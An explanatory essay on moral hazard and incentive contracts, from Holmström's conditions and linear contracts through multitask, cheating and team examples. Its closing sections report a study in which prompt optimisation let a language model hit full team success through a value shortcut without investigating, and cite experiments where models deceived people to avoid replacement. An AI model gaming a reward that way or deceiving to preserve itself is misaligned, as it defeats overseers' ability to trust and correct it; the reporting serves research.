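A colleague's sales belong in a salesperson's contract whenever the same conditions affect both people, because those sales can show whether the market was good or bad. This argument for relative performance pay conflicts with accountants' traditional advice to judge managers only on what they control, since a salesperson doesn't control a colleague's sales. In his 2016 lecture, Holmström warned that colleagues who compete for a bonus may stop helping each other or may collude. He also warned that removing the effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would distort investment decisions that ought to depend on those prices. Firms use relative performance pay less than the basic model suggests they should. *Uncertainty Contracting and Beliefs in Organizations* (2024) notes that division managers' contracts rarely include a relative component,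 even though the theory recommends one when cash flows in different divisions rise and fall together.

### When small changes are the wrong test

The first-order approach replaces the full incentive constraint with a condition on small changes in the agent's action. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, notes that this is safe if and only if the agent's expected payoff is smooth and has a single peak. Otherwise the condition may hold at a lower peak, which was Mirrlees's objection, or even at a low point.

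Suppose the roofer can do any fraction a of the full job, at a cost of 200a dollars, and the chance of a dry winter is 0.2 + 0.6a². The second half of the work does more good than the first, perhaps because a half-stripped roof still leaks. The homeowner wants half a job and calculates that, with a bonus of 333 dollars, the roofer's expected gain from slightly more work equals its cost at a = 0.5. But half a job is the roofer's worst choice under this bonus, because it earns him about 17 dollars on average after costs, while doing nothing or the whole job would earn him about 67 dollars.

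William Rogerson (1985) gave two conditions under which this cannot happen. The first, the monotone likelihood ratio property, requires fₐ/f to rise with x, so that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of effort. Holmström's condition then implies that pay rises with the outcome. The second requires each further unit of effort to add less than the last to the chance of exceeding any given outcome. An agent whose pay rises with the outcome therefore gains less from each further unit of effort, while the disutility of each unit does not fall, so his payoff has a single peak.

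The second condition is very hard to satisfy. If the outcome is effort plus noise, the density of the noise must rise throughout its range, which rules out any bell-shaped distribution. In *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) report Ian Jewitt's observation that no standard distribution satisfies Rogerson's conditions. They add that the conditions are not sufficient when the principal sees several signals. In the repairman example, the second condition fails for running times of more than twice the average.

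Jewitt (1988) replaced it with weaker assumptions about the outcome and an extra one about the agent's preferences. He required fₐ/f to be a rising, concave function of x, meaning one that never gets steeper, and the agent's utility to be a concave function of 1/u′. Together these make the agent's utility a rising, concave function of the outcome. Greater effort then needs to bring diminishing returns only for utility of that shape, whereas Rogerson's second condition ensures diminishing returns for every rising function. The repairman's case meets Jewitt's conditions because his utility is twice 1/u′ and fₐ/f is a straight line in x.

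Holmström's proof of the informativeness principle also relied on the first-order approach. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) examined the principle without that approach in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*. Suppose a manager could shirk, or could spend the firm's money on a hopeless project that interests him. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about shirking, but it has no value if the project is what tempts him, because he would work on it in the office. The signal must help to distinguish the intended action from every alternative that might tempt him.

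Even a signal that meets this stronger requirement can be worthless. In their example, the agent can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk in either of two ways at no cost. Output is high or low, and the signal is A or B. The probabilities are:

| Action | High output, signal A | High output, signal B | Low output, signal A | Low output, signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First way of shirking | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
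| Second way of shirking | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

High output with signal B is evidence against the first way of shirking. Moving some of the reward for high output from signal A to signal B therefore makes the first way less attractive, but it makes the second more attractive by the same amount. The principal's best contract ignores the signal because these effects cancel, which happens only because the numbers balance exactly. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, unless a flat wage can already induce the intended action, a signal that can distinguish that action from every alternative has value in all but a negligible set of cases.

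### The linear model

Holmström's condition also has a problem in what looks like the most natural case, where x = a + ε and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then fₐ/f = (x − a)/σ², which falls without limit as the outcome gets worse. The right side of the condition eventually becomes negative, but 1/u′ is always positive, so no schedule can satisfy the condition everywhere. In this case, Mirrlees's enormous penalties come close to the first best.

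Many economists restrict the principal to a linear contract, t = αx + β, where α is the agent's share of the outcome and β is a fixed wage. Let effort cost ½ca², where c measures how quickly it becomes harder to do more. If the agent has exponential utility, which means that his attitude to a gamble does not depend on his wealth, his payoff is equivalent to a certain income of

αa + β − ½ca² − ½rα²σ².

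He chooses a = α/c. The fixed wage moves money between the parties without changing their total, so the best share maximises

α/c − α²/(2c) − ½rα²σ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

Suppose a salesperson's effort is measured in dollars of expected revenue. If c = 0.001, r = 0.001 and the standard deviation of revenue is 1,000 dollars, then rcσ² = 1, so his share is one half. He produces 500 dollars of revenue on average, compared with 1,000 in the first best, and the surplus is 250 dollars instead of 500. Lower effort and risk each account for 125 dollars of the loss. If the standard deviation doubles, his share falls to one fifth.

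In the same example, the company can increase the surplus by using a relative measure. Suppose a colleague's revenue has the same variance as the salesperson's and a correlation of 0.8 with it. If the company subtracts 0.8 times the colleague's revenue from the salesperson's before applying his share, the variance falls by 64 per cent. His best share rises to about 0.74 and the surplus to about 368 dollars.

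In 1987, Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a reason for using linear contracts. They thought the extreme penalties were optimal because the agent had too few choices. He picked one level of effort, while the principal could fine-tune the payment for every possible outcome. A real salesperson can watch his sales during the month, and if he has a bonus target, he may stop working once he reaches it or delay orders when he has no hope of reaching it. With a fixed commission, the next sale is worth the same to him however much he has already sold.

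In their model, the agent either makes a sale or does not in each of many periods, and he chooses his effort after seeing all earlier results. The principal pays at the end and may use the whole history of sales. They proved that if the agent has exponential utility and his effort has a monetary cost, the best contract rewards each sale equally, so his final pay is linear in total sales. They also proved a continuous-time version, in which the agent controls the average growth of output but not its variance. Total output is then normally distributed, and the principal can find her best contract by solving the simple linear model. The theorem does not imply that linear pay is optimal when the agent chooses effort only once, as in Mirrlees's case. Later work defends linear contracts for what they guarantee a principal who does not know all the actions open to the agent.

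### Piece rates at Safelite

The best-known evidence that workers respond to pay for output comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a Harvard case study by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes the chief executive's complaint about hourly pay. Installers were paid for eight hours a day but fitted about two and a half windshields, though each took about an hour, not counting travel.

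In 1994 the company began paying installers about 20 dollars per windshield instead of an hourly wage, with a guaranteed minimum of about 11 dollars an hour. It phased in the scheme over 19 months, so Edward Lazear could observe most of the roughly 2,750 workers under both systems. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and that profits also increased.

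Comparing the same installer before and after the change separates the effect on effort from changes in who worked there. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the average worker's response to the incentive raised productivity by about 22 per cent, which was about half the total gain. The rest came from selection, because piece rates attracted more productive people to the company. Lazear did not assign workers at random, and the new scheme followed a change of management, so other improvements could account for some of the increase. But in Bruce Shearer's field experiment at a tree-planting company, piece rates also raised productivity by more than 20 per cent compared with fixed wages.

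Both jobs produce output that a company can easily count. The studies support the assumption behind the incentive constraint, that people work harder when their pay depends on the result. They do not test the prediction, from the formula for α, that employers offer weaker incentives when results are noisier.

### Do riskier jobs carry weaker incentives?

In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) collected the evidence on that prediction. Of eleven studies of executives and related stock-option schemes, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no significant relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable. Franchisees have much stronger incentives than salaried managers of company-owned shops. Of five studies of the choice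 between franchising and company ownership, three found more franchising where risk was higher and two found no relationship.

Prendergast explains this by arguing that uncertainty also affects how much the principal leaves the agent to decide. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada, where it knows the business well, and in Armenia, where it does not. The company can tell the manager in Canada what to do and check that he does it, so it pays him a salary. In Armenia it needs the manager to decide what is worth doing, so it ties his pay to the project's profit to encourage good decisions.

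In Prendergast's simplest model, the agent can see which of two projects is better and the principal cannot. If their returns are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, choosing the better one adds σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average, so the benefit of delegating grows with uncertainty. If paying for output costs the principal 10 more than supervising the agent's work, and the agent's own preference between the projects is negligible, she should delegate and pay for output once σ exceeds about 18. The model leaves out the usual cost of risk because its agents are risk neutral. Prendergast accepts that this cost exists but argues that the value of delegation can outweigh it.

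Some of the evidence fits this account. All eight studies that he cites on the cost of supervision found more franchising where direct supervision was harder, for instance because the shop was far from headquarters. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, tobacco was a riskier crop than rice, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole harvest. Tobacco farmers also had more decisions to make, because they could change how much they planted as prices changed, while rice land was usually unsuitable for other crops. The prediction can reverse if uncertainty also makes results easier to manipulate. If the Armenian manager can more easily falsify his accounts, tying his pay to profit becomes less attractive.

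Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini offered another reply in 2002, which keeps the standard model. People who mind risk less may choose riskier work. Suppose a job in the salesperson example has twice the variance but attracts someone whose r is only a quarter as large. Then rcσ² falls from 1 to 0.5, and the best share rises from one half to two thirds. A researcher who cannot observe r would see stronger incentives in the riskier job, even though each contract follows the formula. When Ackerberg and Botticini allowed for this matching in data on sharecropping, they found that wealthier farmers, who can bear risk more easily, were more likely to rent their land for a fixed sum, as the standard model predicts.

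## One agent with several tasks

Risk cannot fully explain why incentives are so often weak, because many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of the work accurately. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) offer another explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Most jobs have several parts, and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

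In the model, the agent chooses a list of efforts a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each task, at a joint cost C(a). The efforts are worth B(a) to the principal. She sees a noisy measure xᵢ = aᵢ + εᵢ of each one and pays α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β. As in the linear model with one task, the fixed wage β only moves money between the parties, so the best rates maximise

B(a) − C(a) − ½ r Var(pay),

given that the agent picks the efforts that suit him best. He works at each task until a little more effort would cost him as much as it earns, so αᵢ = ∂C/∂aᵢ.

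The principal could set each rate by the single-task formula if the agent's cost of effort on each task did not depend on his effort on the others, and if the measurement errors were independent. But an hour spent on one task leaves the agent with less time and energy for the others. When the principal raises the rate for one task, the agent does more of it, which makes the other tasks harder for him, so he cuts back on them.

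### When the principal cannot measure quality

Suppose a school can measure how much effort a teacher puts into basic skills, a₁, with noise of variance σ², but has no measure of her effort on higher-order thinking, a₂. The two are worth B₁a₁ + B₂a₂ to the school. Her cost is

½(a₁² + a₂²) + g a₁a₂,

where g, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two tasks compete for her attention. Both efforts are relative to what she would do unprompted, so a negative a₂ means that she gives higher-order thinking less attention than she would on a flat wage. With one task, the level of unprompted effort makes no difference to the best contract. Here it matters because the contract can reduce it.

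If the school pays a rate α on test results, the teacher's best choice satisfies

a₁ + g a₂ = α and a₂ + g a₁ = 0.

The second equation gives a₂ = −g a₁, so each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes g units away from higher-order thinking. Substituting this into the first gives

a₁ = α/(1 − g²) and a₂ = −gα/(1 − g²).

These efforts cost the teacher ½α²/(1 − g²), and the total surplus is

[α(B₁ − gB₂) − ½α²]/(1 − g²) − ½rα²σ².

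Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best rate:

α = (B₁ − gB₂)/(1 + rσ²(1 − g²)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of effort on basic skills minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. With g = 0.5, rσ² = 1 and B₁ = 1, the results are:

| Value of higher-order thinking (B₂) | Best rate on test results | Change in effort on basic skills | Change in effort on higher-order thinking |
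|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | +0.76 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | +0.19 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A school that ignored higher-order thinking would pay 0.57. If the two kinds of teaching were equally valuable, this rate would produce no more surplus than a flat wage. If higher-order thinking were worth twice as much, this rate would produce less. A more accurate test would not help in that case, because the formula's numerator is zero however noisy the test is. When B₂ is above 2, the formula gives a negative rate, which would reward low scores. Teachers could easily lower scores without teaching anything better, so the best practical rate is zero.

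The dispute over teachers' pay therefore depends on how valuable the untested work is and whether it competes with the tested work. Work on one task can also make another easier. If careful lesson preparation helped with both kinds of teaching, g could be −0.5, and with B₂ = 1 the best rate would rise to 0.86.

### Fixed wages, rules and separate jobs

When tasks are close substitutes, even a small reward for one shifts a lot of effort to it from the other. With g = 0.9, a rate of 0.1 raises effort on the measured task by 0.53 and lowers it on the other by 0.47. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate the extreme case with a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how he divides it, so he divides it as she asks. If she pays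 anything for punctuality, he puts all his attention into that. They assume that the job is worthless if he gives no attention to the unmeasured part, so the best contract is a flat fee, even if he does not mind risk.

They use this to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality. They acknowledge that such rewards may also be rare in home renovation because homeowners often change the design midway, which would make a deadline meaningless. Prendergast (1999) predicts more generally that employers will rarely use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many opportunities to shift their effort.

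Ownership also affects how strong the incentives should be. A worker who earns a piece rate on his employer's machine may produce more by neglecting maintenance. If he owns the machine, he bears the loss when it wears out and may even be too careful with it, so he needs stronger rewards for output. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employed their own salespeople in one district and used independent representatives in another. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring individual sales. This fits their model if salespeople also build customer goodwill, which the company cannot measure at all.

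An employer can also get more effort on a task by forbidding the alternatives. Suppose an hour of a clerk's work is worth 50 dollars to his employer, and h hours a week of private business are worth 60h − 5h² dollars to him. The employer can ban private business but cannot limit it. If the clerk keeps 10 dollars of each hour's output, he will spend five hours a week on private business. This is worth 175 dollars to him but displaces 250 dollars of work, so the employer should ban it. If he keeps 45 dollars, he will spend only an hour and a half on it. This is worth about 79 dollars to him and displaces 75 dollars of work, so the employer should allow it.

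The model therefore predicts that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that bureaucratic rules may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, even though the rules forbid some activities that would be worth allowing if the principal could see everything.

The principal can also change how tasks are grouped into jobs. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of two identical workers and many small tasks, each task should belong to one worker, since rewarding both for the same result would expose both to its noise. The principal should put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another, with weaker incentives and less demanding work. If the school in the example could hire one teacher for basic skills only, her best rate would be 0.5, however valuable the other teaching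 was. A colleague with weak incentives or a flat wage could do the other teaching.

Such a division is often impossible. A factory worker who makes a part determines both how quickly he makes it and how well. The result also assumes independent measurement errors. If the errors in two tasks tend to move together, giving the tasks to different people reduces the risk each person bears and lets the principal compare their results.

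### A precise measure of the wrong thing

In the teaching example, the school cannot measure some of the work. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that pay based on a measure that differs from the principal's objective generally fails to achieve the first best, even if the agent is risk neutral. Even a very precise measure can justify only weak incentives, because the agent can raise it in ways that do the principal little good or even harm her.

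Georgiadis gives Volkswagen as an example. In 2008 its leaders planned a large increase in American sales and promised executives and engineers generous rewards for meeting targets. Employees could raise sales by improving the cars or by cheating on emissions. Suppose that each unit of improvement is worth 1 to the company, each unit of cheating costs it 0.5, and both raise sales by 1. An employee who does a units of either activity bears a cost of ½a². If the company pays a rate α on sales, he does α units of each, and the total surplus is

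α − 0.5α − α².

The best rate is 0.25, even though the company can count sales exactly. It would be 1 if cheating were impossible, and zero if each unit of cheating cost the company 1 or more.

The official emissions test was also precise, but it measured emissions in a laboratory, while regulators wanted clean cars on the road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised the published driving pattern used in the test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road.

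The settlement required Volkswagen to test its vehicles in use with similar portable equipment, which brings the measure closer to what regulators care about. According to the Justice Department, the fraud began because engineers found that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. The department does not mention bonuses, so the case illustrates Baker's point but is weak evidence that sales incentives caused the fraud.

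### Teachers who changed the answers

Better evidence of cheating comes from Chicago's public schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) examined third to seventh graders' answers to every question on reading and mathematics tests from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and rose little or fell the next. They also looked for suspicious answers, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who missed easy ones.

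In most classes, suspicious answers and unusual score changes were only weakly related, but unusual score changes were much more common in the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt calculated how common these changes would have been in that group if the weak relationship had continued, and attributed the excess to cheating by teachers or administrators. They estimated that cheating occurred on at least one test in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they simulated cheating by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method caught it less than 60 per cent of the time.

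The estimate assumes that the relationship between the two signs would have stayed weak without cheating. In 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classes under controlled conditions, which let Jacob and Levitt check their method. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, compared with a city average of 14.3, but lost 16.2 points on the retest a few weeks later. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points and gained another half a point on the retest.

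Jacob and Levitt used a reform that began in 1996 to test whether incentives affected cheating. The city put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In the simplest comparison, the average increase in cheating was not statistically significant. But in classes one standard deviation below average, one rule raised the rate of suspected cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent on each test. Higher-achieving classes, which had little to fear from either rule, showed no significant change.

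Classes whose own teacher gave the test were about 50 per cent more likely to show signs of cheating. Having someone else give the test is another use of job design, and it is much easier than finding a perfect measure of teaching.

### When a fine changes what people do unprompted

The multitask model treats the agent's unprompted effort as fixed, but a payment or fine may change it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After observing the centres for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine in six chosen at random. Parents who were at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels, or nearly 3 dollars, per child. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks and observed the centres for four more.

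| | Late pick-ups a week per centre, before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A popular explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the teachers to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also propose that parents learned something from the fine, without losing any motive to be on time. The original contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something worse than a small charge, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. They could infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Removing it did not restore their uncertainty, which would explain why lateness stayed high. The attendance figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

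Later studies have found the opposite effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented participants in online survey experiments with a similar situation. Participants expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral and social concerns did not shift as the popular explanation predicts. But people may not behave as they expect to in a hypothetical case, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini observed real parents.

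Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied real fines in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French city with 32 municipal after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the city introduced a fine. The city had consulted parents and explained how lateness burdened staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude children in extreme cases. The threat of exclusion fits the explanation based on information, because parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. But the scheme differed from the one in Haifa in several ways, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

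## Several agents on one project

When several people work on the same project, the principal may see only their combined output. Suppose two roofers form a partnership. Each chooses an effort a, which adds a dollars to the partnership's income and costs him a²/2,000 dollars. Their joint surplus is highest, at 1,000 dollars, when each chooses a = 1,000. But if they split the income equally, each keeps only half of every extra dollar he brings in, so he chooses a = 500 and the surplus falls to 750 dollars. Ten partners splitting the income equally would each choose a = 100, and their surplus would be 950 dollars instead of 5,000.

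In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that no other way of dividing the income would solve the problem. Let x be the team's output, vᵢ(aᵢ) agent i's cost of effort and sᵢ(x) his pay, and suppose that pay always adds up to output. If efforts are efficient, the last bit of each agent's effort costs him exactly what it adds to output:

vᵢ′(aᵢ) = ∂x/∂aᵢ.

An agent who slacks enough to lower output by a tiny amount ε therefore saves himself effort worth about ε. His pay must fall by at least about that much to deter him. No one can tell from output who slacked, so the pay of all n agents must fall by this amount, or about nε in total. But the agents' pay adds up to output, so total pay falls by only ε, which is a contradiction when there is more than one agent.

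In a shorter proof, each agent would have to keep all of an extra dollar, which is impossible because the agents' shares of it add up to one. As Border (2004) points out in *Moral hazard in teams*, this proof rules out only smooth sharing rules. The argument above also covers bonuses and other jumps in pay.

The theorem assumes a single measure of output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that efficient sharing rules generally exist when there are enough separate measures. If each agent chooses one level of effort, a team of three or more needs two measures and a pair needs three. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that when partners can rank one another's efforts, a contest based on that ranking can produce efficient effort while the team still shares everything it earns.

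### Someone to keep the shortfall

The two roofers could also agree that each receives 1,000 dollars if their joint income reaches 2,000, and that they throw the money away if it falls short. A roofer who expects his partner to work properly then earns 1,000 − 500 = 500 dollars by doing the same, and nothing if he does any less.

But if they earn 1,990 dollars, they would rather share the money than discard it, and if both expect this, the threat does not work. For it to work, someone outside the team has to be entitled to keep the money. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that a team needs an owner to watch its members. In Holmström's account, the owner can be useful without watching anyone, because she makes the penalty credible.

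The rule does not guarantee success, because both roofers staying idle is also an equilibrium. A roofer who expects the other to do nothing would have to produce all 2,000 dollars himself, at a cost of 2,000, to collect 1,000.

Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in 1984 that the outsider now profits when the team fails. She could secretly offer one roofer 1,200 dollars to choose an effort of 990. He would clear about 710 dollars instead of 500. She would keep the income of 1,990 and have 790 left after the bribe, while the other roofer would be paid nothing for his work. Marx and Squintani note that the law, or company or union policy, may also forbid group penalties, and they study schemes in which team members monitor one another instead.

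Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposes a "massacre" contract that keeps the money inside the team. After a bad result, every member is fined except one, chosen at random, who collects the fines. The total paid out does not change, but risk-averse members fear the lottery, so the contract can deter shirking when an ordinary sharing rule cannot. Partners who expect to keep working together can also promise one another bonuses. Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo (2017), in *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, show that such promises can produce efficient effort when members have private information about the project. If the private information is about their own costs of effort, they still need an outsider.

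### How many people to hire

A principal who owns the project and hires the team keeps whatever she does not pay out, so she need not balance a budget. She still has to pay each worker enough to stop him relying on the others. Dütting and colleagues describe a model in which the project either succeeds, and is worth 1, or fails, and is worth nothing. Let f(S) be the probability of success when the workers in set S make an effort, and let worker i receive a share αᵢ of a success. He works if

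αᵢ f(S) − cᵢ ≥ αᵢ f(S without i),

so the smallest share that works is

αᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)],

his cost divided by his marginal contribution. A worker who makes little difference needs a large share.

Suppose effort costs each of two workers 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one works and 0.8 if both do, and it fails if neither does.

| | One worker | Two workers |
|---|---|---|
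| Marginal contribution of each | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of a success for each | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Principal's expected profit | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27 |
| Total welfare | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The principal hires one worker, although two would create more value. The second worker adds 0.3 to the expected reward but raises the principal's expected wage bill from 0.1 to 0.53. Part of the increase goes to the first worker, who needs a larger share because the project can now succeed without him.

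A different problem arises when workers make each other more productive. If one worker alone succeeds with probability 0.3 and a second raises that probability by 0.5, a share of 0.2 is enough for a worker who expects his colleague to work. A worker who expects his colleague to shirk will shirk too, since 0.2 × 0.3 is less than his cost of working. The principal can prevent this by offering one of them slightly more than 1/3, which makes working worthwhile whatever his colleague does. The other can then count on him and needs only slightly more than 0.2. Equal shares would have to be about 1/3 each. Georgiadis reports Eyal Winter's general result from 2004 that, when efforts are complementary, the cheapest scheme that makes working the only equilibrium pays identical workers differently.

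For a single agent, the principal could solve one linear program per action. With a team, the number of possible groups doubles with each candidate, and 30 candidates give her more than a billion. Finding the best group is computationally hard even when each person's contribution does not depend on who else works, though in that case a fast algorithm can come as close to the best profit as she likes. If contributions diminish as the team grows, fast algorithms can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit, but not a fraction arbitrarily close to one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These algorithms start with a group that is likely to succeed and remove members, which raises the marginal contributions of those who remain and so lowers the shares they need.

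### Paying by rank

If the principal can see each agent's output, she can make the agents compete in a tournament, where pay depends only on rank. Suppose two salespeople have the same cost of effort as the roofers and do not mind risk. Their revenues also depend on the market and on individual luck. The market affects both equally, so a slump does not change who wins. Luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 dollars. When they work equally hard, an extra dollar of revenue raises a salesperson's chance of winning by about 0.056 percentage points. A prize of about 1,770 dollars therefore makes that extra dollar worth a dollar to him, and both choose the efficient effort of 1,000.

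Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen began the formal study of tournaments in 1981. Holmström's 1981 draft of *Moral Hazard in Teams* says that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing agents helps only because it extracts information. Rank discards some of that information, so a contract that uses both absolute and relative performance generally does better than a tournament. But a tournament has one advantage, as Georgiadis notes. The principal must award the prize to someone, so she cannot save money by claiming that everyone did badly.

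The salespeople can defeat the scheme by agreeing to do nothing. Each would still win half the time and would save effort worth 500 dollars. But once one stops working, the other could improve his chances with very little effort, so the agreement is likely to last only if they can watch each other. Evidence from farm work fits this. A 2005 study by Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul, as described by Georgiadis, found that workers produced less under relative pay than under individual piece rates, but only if they could easily monitor each other. When workers can do so, joint pay may suit the principal better, because they can use what they see to keep one another working.

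Sabotage requires no agreement. Destroying a dollar of a rival's revenue improves a salesperson's chance of winning as much as earning a dollar himself. Suppose that destroying revenue costs him four times as much as earning the same amount. With a prize of 1,770 dollars, each salesperson would earn 1,000 dollars for the company and destroy 250 dollars of the other's revenue. The company could reduce the damage by cutting the prize, and a prize of about 1,060 dollars would maximize total surplus. Lazear argued in 1989 that the risk of sabotage gives firms a reason to keep pay differences small.

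### Language models that can help a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned the team problem into a text game. In the basic version, two models each have a case with four options. The options have different stated values, and one is secretly unsafe. Only the other model can find out which one. To investigate, it gives up 0.10 points and the chance to earn 0.35 by answering an easy question. It can then post a warning before both models make their final choices. A model earns 0.15 for choosing the most valuable safe option in its own case, and both earn another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

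If warnings are accurate and a model without one chooses wrongly, the payoffs are:

| | Partner investigates | Partner answers the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer the easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to investigate, and also for both to answer. Investigating is much riskier, because an agent is better off doing it only if the partner investigates with a probability above 0.9.

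Malenfant tested fourteen models with downloadable weights and four leading commercial ones. In a separate test, he scripted a partner that always cooperated, varied the model's private share of the team reward and recorded 3,015 decisions from each of five models. The last column below covers the decisions in which investigating helped the team but left the model with a net loss.

| Model | Investigated in the basic game | Both cases correct | Investigated at a private loss |
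|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 0% | 98% |

Nine of the fourteen downloadable models investigated less than 15 per cent of the time. These figures do not separate unwillingness from incompetence, because an unreadable answer counted as a failure to investigate. Mistral NeMo 12B, for example, gave fully readable answers in only 7 per cent of cases. Some models investigated but rarely helped. Gemma-2-2B investigated 78 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of opportunities ended with a correct warning that the partner used.

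The agents investigated less often when it cost more and more often when the team reward was larger. Sol investigated 99 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 4 per cent at 0.40, while Opus went from 100 per cent at no cost to 13 per cent at 0.40. Opus's rate also fell from 90 per cent in pairs to 15 per cent in teams of ten. Each member's reward for a team success stayed the same, but success now required all ten to choose correctly. Investigating was worth the cost only if each of the other nine investigated with a probability of almost 0.99. Sol still investigated 96 per cent of the time, but its teams succeeded only 69 per cent of the time, which was not often enough to cover the cost.

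With the scripted partner, Sol and Nemotron switched almost exactly where the incentive constraint predicts. Fable nearly always investigated, even at a loss. It answered questions about the payoffs correctly, and in its written explanations it typically put the other case's safety above a small private gain. Yet in the basic game, where it could not count on its partner, it usually took the easy points, so its behaviour in one version was a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

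Training and new instructions also changed behaviour. An automatic method for improving prompts raised Muse's team success from 22 to 100 per cent and cut its investigations from 51 per cent to almost none. The most valuable option in the game was always unsafe, and the new prompts told the model to choose the second most valuable. When Malenfant assigned the unsafe option independently of value, success fell to 12.5 per cent. He then designed a method that compares cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and rewards an investigation only if it improves the result. With this method, Muse and Opus investigated and succeeded every time, however he assigned the unsafe option, but they also paid for many warnings that made no difference.

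The costs were numbers in a prompt, and the commercial models played only 45 rounds per setting in the basic game. The experiment shows how these models respond to stated payoffs, which may differ from how they respond to real limits on time or computing power.

### Are teams of AI systems a principal–agent problem?

Many AI products now use one model to divide up a task and others to carry out the parts. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that contract theory applies to such systems because the supervising model lacks information and there are conflicting goals. The supervisor cannot take in everything its sub-agents read, interpret their internal calculations or rely on their accounts of their reasoning, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, the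 paper cites experiments in which models deceived people to avoid replacement.

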